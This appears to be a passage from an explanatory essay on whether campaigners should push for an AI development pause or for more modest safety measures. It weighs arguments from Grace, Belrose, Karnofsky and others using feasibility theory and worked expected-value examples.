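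The voluntary promises have held up worse. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards in February 2026, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

### Push for what would be enough

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that people who fear extinction from AI apply a double standard. She complains that they spent about 15 years trying to design a safe superhuman AI, then dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. She compares them to a friend who doesn't really want to go to the beach and finds a new obstacle each time you remove one.

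Grace points out that societies often hold back valuable technologies. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Almost no country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, and this restraint required no explicit agreement. These cases show that restraint is possible, but the vaccine ban also shows that it can be unwise. AI is harder to restrain than human cloning, which never had nearly as many customers or investors.

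She thinks even a year or two of delay could be worth a lot. Safety research would continue, relations between governments might improve, and public opinion might shift quickly, as it did at the start of the Covid pandemic. But she is tentative about particular measures and mainly asks people to consider them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks much stricter measures are needed. In an essay that Grace quotes, he argues that restraint by the leading developers "just delays this time limit", because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He expects that two years after one developer could destroy the world, five others could too. He thinks only a worldwide stop to progress in both hardware and software would remove the limit. MIRI researchers' 2025 proposal for a coalition led by the United States and China follows the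 same reasoning. If they are right, SB 53 and a local data-centre ban are both far too weak, so it hardly matters which is easier to pass.

Predictions differ on how much campaigning can change. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher whom Grace also quotes, expected attempts to slow AI by regulation to fail, because everyone likes research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought such attempts would turn AI researchers against the people who worry about safety. Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would bring a decent slowdown.

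Events in 2026 counted against both of them. Researchers inside the labs publicly called for slower development, which is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's second fear. But the heads of two leading companies also said they were willing to slow down, and the pauses that had ended by then had lasted only weeks. Convincing leaders is evidently not enough while each waits for the others. Byrnes's forecast about regulation has held up better, since no government has legislated a pause.

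### Would rivals stop too?

Grace uses a simple game to examine the claim that rivals would always race ahead. Two sides each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is a chance *p* of a disaster in which both sides lose 10 units. Grace works out the results when *p* is 0, 50% and 100%, and her payoffs imply these general formulas for what one side can expect:

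| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| **Hold back** | −10 | 0 |

If *p* is below 45%, each side does better by building, regardless of what the other does, as in an ordinary arms race. If *p* is above 90%, each does better by holding back. Between those values, each does better by matching the other, so both would stop if each could trust the other to stop.

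Grace made up the numbers, and the thresholds depend on them. If each side lost 100 units in a disaster instead of 10, joint restraint would beat building alone once *p* passed about 8%. In a survey that Grace cites, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction at 5–10%, a range that includes that threshold. Whether a rival would agree to stop therefore depends partly on how dangerous it thinks AI is, and new evidence can change that view.

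The AI researcher Nora Belrose is much less hopeful. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), she doubts that anyone could persuade every important government that AI is so hard to make safe, and notes that China's public is among the most optimistic about AI. She also argues that each country would gain by signing an agreement and secretly continuing its research.

### Divide the work

Byrnes feared that calls for a slowdown would cost safety researchers the goodwill of AI developers. Grace replies that other people can make those calls, such as unions, parents and religious conservatives, who also have a stake in AI and don't need a good relationship with OpenAI. Karnofsky did not campaign for a pause, but he thought someone should, partly to learn how far the public could be mobilised.

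Two replies to Karnofsky show how uncertain that was in 2023. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that public stigma could shut the industry down without formal regulation, much as moral campaigns had succeeded against other evils. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought the companies were already too powerful for an informal backlash to slow them much.

The main practical difficulty with dividing the work is that people can mistake silence for opposition. Karnofsky worried that people would think he opposed a pause because he didn't advocate one. An organisation that asks only for research money may likewise seem to oppose stricter rules unless it says it favours them, but it may lose some of its access by saying so.

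### Impossible or merely unlikely?

When politicians call a measure impossible, they usually mean it is unlikely. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* starts from the rough idea that something is feasible if people could actually bring it about. Lawford-Smith's *Understanding Political Feasibility* (2012) distinguishes feasibility as a yes-or-no question from feasibility as a matter of degree.

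In the yes-or-no sense, an outcome *O* is feasible if someone has an available action *A* that gives it any chance at all, so that *P*(*O* | *A*) > 0. Only what she calls hard constraints, such as logic, the laws of nature or an absolute lack of money or workers, can rule it out. Feasibility can also be a matter of degree, measured by the probability of *O* given the best available action. Soft constraints, such as economic systems, political institutions and culture, lower that probability without making it zero.

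A filibuster, a hostile president and a rich lobby are all soft constraints. A pause on AI is therefore feasible in the yes-or-no sense, but so is almost every political proposal, so Lawford-Smith thinks it is more useful to ask how feasible a proposal is. She would weigh the answer against how good the outcome would be and how risky it is to pursue, so an unlikely goal can be worth pursuing if success would be very good.

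Feasibility also changes over time. Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese now, but she can learn it by taking a class. Similarly, a campaign that cannot win the support of 60 senators this year may be able to change the conditions that prevent it.

Feasibility also depends on who is acting. Lawford-Smith counts other people's unwillingness as a constraint on what someone can achieve, but not the person's own. In her example, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave their country, even if he doesn't want to. A pause is likewise much more feasible for the president and the leaders of Congress than for a campaign group. A senator who calls a pause unrealistic because senators won't vote for it is partly counting his own unwillingness as a constraint.

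The philosopher David Estlund makes a related point about duty in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011). He accepts that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, but he thinks a person can do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. He observes that some men cannot stand to be at a business meeting with a woman, and that this doesn't release them from the duty not to discriminate. The philosopher David Wiens disputes the claim that people can still do what they cannot bring themselves to do, and Estlund defends it in *Reply to Wiens* (2015).

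If Estlund is right, a company that ought to stop a dangerous project still has that duty if it refuses. But the duty doesn't determine what campaigners should propose. Estlund calls an institutional proposal "worthless" if it ignores how people will actually behave.

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe a Professor Procrastinate, who ought to agree to review a book and then write the review. But if he agrees, he will never write it, so many people conclude that he ought not to agree. Similarly, a government might have a duty to pause AI development and enforce the pause, yet do more harm than good by announcing a pause it will not enforce.

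### The odds and what moves them

The likelihood of success is a poor guide by itself because it leaves out how much a policy would reduce risk. Suppose a donor can fund a campaign for either a safety budget or a restriction. The budget is very likely to pass but would reduce risk only a little, while the restriction is very unlikely to pass but would reduce risk fifteen times as much.

| | Safety budget | Restriction |
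|---|---|---|
| Value if adopted | 0.2 | 3 |
| Chance without the donor's campaign | 80% | 5% |
| Expected value | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Chance with the campaign | 85% | 7% |
| Gain from the campaign | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The two measures have almost the same expected value before the donor does anything. But most of that value would exist without her, so she should compare how much value her money would add to each by improving its odds. The same money adds six times as much value if she spends it on the restriction, even though the restriction would still fail 93% of the time.

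Now suppose that a failed campaign for the restriction does damage *b* that would not occur without the campaign, perhaps by turning moderate legislators against all AI rules. The gain from the restriction campaign falls to 0.06 − 0.93*b*. The budget becomes the better choice once *b* exceeds about 0.054, which is less than 2% of the restriction's value.

However, if other groups will campaign for the restriction anyway, most of that damage will happen with or without the donor. Her money would then slightly reduce the damage by making failure less likely. The limited evidence on radical demands also gives little reason to expect a large backlash against peaceful campaigns.

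The odds also depend on who is asking. A group of engineers with no lobbying experience might raise the restriction's chances by only 0.2 percentage points, a gain of 0.006. If their expertise could raise the budget's chances by the full five points, they would do better to ask for the budget. A union with members in every district might do better to ask for the restriction. A single donor could have reason to split her money between the two, because the first million dollars spent on a campaign may achieve far more than the tenth.

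### Laws that pass but do not work

In the example, any restriction that passes counts as a success. Belrose argues that campaigners should judge a pause by the version that governments would probably adopt. She expects a real pause to leave out some countries, as well as chip development, since chips have so many other uses.

Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, which would make it 16 times greater after a ten-year pause. Once the pause ended, AI could improve very suddenly, leaving researchers little time to notice and correct faults. During the pause they could study only older models, and Belrose thinks that safety research went badly before 2020 because researchers had no powerful general models to work on. A shorter pause would cause a much smaller jump, since the computing power a dollar buys would grow only about 32% in one year.

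Scott Alexander's survey of the debate, *Pause For Thought*, includes the related objection that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey a pause. Some of Belrose's critics defended a national pause as a stopgap until governments agreed on a global one. In the discussion under *AI pause will likely backfire*, she replied that calling it a stopgap does not mean a global pause will follow.

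All these harms, such as researchers moving abroad, would occur only if a pause became law, so Belrose's objection does not depend on whether a pause is popular. She would oppose a global pause even if governments could agree on one, because she fears that the authority needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

Grace worries much less about badly designed rules. She argues that slowing down a broad activity takes little skill, since there are many more ways for something to work badly than well. But this answers only part of Belrose's objection, because a badly designed law could slow AI in general and still slow safety research more, or shift development to people who care less about safety.

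Karnofsky thought a moratorium on larger training runs would probably be good if Congress passed it with broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first and chips kept improving, because it would show other countries how serious the danger was. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to overturn it. He had little confidence in either judgement, but if he is right, public support affects how much good a pause would do as well as whether it can be adopted.

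A pause designed to meet Belrose's objections would also be harder to pass. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, replied to Karnofsky that the public might support a pause on larger models but not one that covered hardware, which could effectively dismantle Nvidia and destroy many jobs. One commenter on *Holly Elmore's Shortform* guessed that people who like regulation in the abstract support it less when they have to imagine real officials carrying it out.

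To include this risk in the invented example, suppose a well-designed restriction is worth 3 and a botched one is worth −1. Ignoring any backlash, the restriction campaign beats the budget campaign only if an adopted restriction is worth more than 0.5 on average. That requires a more than 37.5% chance that an adopted restriction is well designed.

### Too little time, or a sudden opening

Karnofsky saw a serious risk, above 10%, that AI able to transform the world would arrive within a few years. He thought adequate protection would take longer, possibly decades. If he is right, grants for safety research could easily win political approval and still produce results too late, which is a strong argument for measures that delay such AI.

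But passing a law also takes time. In the example, the restriction would lose its advantage if the danger had a five-in-six chance of arriving before the law took effect, provided that the research paid off sooner. Grace also describes an argument for saving any slowdown until later. If society can slow AI only for a limited time, it may learn most by waiting until models closely resemble the dangerous ones. She thinks this could go either way.

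A crisis can change a measure's chances of passing faster than any campaign can. Political scientists use the term "policy window" for a short period when those chances are unusually good. Supporters can prepare for one by drafting a bill, recruiting sponsors from both parties and settling the technical definitions that opponents are likely to attack. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors, for example, had a draft ready before the July 2026 breach.

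Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of a serious incident in the next three years. After such an incident, a restriction worth 3 would have a 25% chance of passing if supporters had a bill ready and a 10% chance if they had to improvise. Preparing the bill would be worth 0.3 × 0.15 × 3 = 0.135, more than twice as much as the restriction campaign in the earlier example. Preparation is also cheap, and it should provoke little backlash because supporters can do much of it quietly. A bill that experts have examined for a year is also less likely to be one of the botched laws that Belrose fears.

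Companies and researchers can prepare too. Grace suggests that they agree in advance on precautions for particular situations, as geneticists did at the Asilomar conference, where they drew up rules prohibiting some experiments.

However, the July breach produced no law, so even a well-prepared measure may need a different Congress or a worse incident to pass. And if the first disaster large enough to make Congress act is also too large to recover from, the bill will pass too late.

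### Whose acceptance counts?

Political acceptability depends on both the wishes of the public and the power of organised groups, and in a democracy these deserve different treatment. Campaigners have good reason to respect the public's wishes. If most voters want a rule, campaigners have less reason to drop it because its opponents hired better lobbyists, although they still have to plan for the lobbying.

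Polls suggest that voters want mandatory safety standards and prefer them to a ban. Supporters of a ban can legitimately try to change people's minds. It would be harder to justify slipping a ban into a large bill after a disaster, before the public had time to consider it. Lawford-Smith similarly distinguishes forcing through reforms that clash with people's deepest beliefs from using education to change those beliefs gradually.

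Safety budgets can raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since voters who don't notice a budget have not agreed to it.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how well safety research is going. In 2023 Belrose thought it had made great strides and would keep doing so if researchers could study stronger models. In that case, a safety budget could be worth far more than 0.2, and a pause might have negative value. If safety research instead needs breakthroughs that nobody can schedule, as Karnofsky thought, the budget might achieve very little unless something also slows AI down.

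The two sides also disagree about whether a partial restriction is better than none. Belrose expects it to shift AI development to less careful people, while Grace expects it to slow development overall. Evidence on where researchers and computing power go after a country or state tightens its rules would help test these predictions.

Advocates of a pause also have to show that campaigning can make one meaningfully more likely. Grace's evidence in 2022 was mostly personal, including conversations with Uber drivers and a makeup artist who readily accepted that AI might be dangerous. Public concern is now well documented, but far fewer than 60 senators would vote for a pause, and nobody has measured how many more votes campaigning would win.

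People who would divide the work between the two approaches can leave some of these questions open, because they expect to learn from both. But their plan depends on the two efforts not damaging each other much, and on having enough money and skilled people for both. A small field may not have enough.

Some of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, because polls and forecasts can't settle how much weight people should give their own generation. A long delay might make later generations safer while people alive today died of diseases that advanced AI could have cured. Grace suspects that this prospect makes some people reluctant to consider slowing down.
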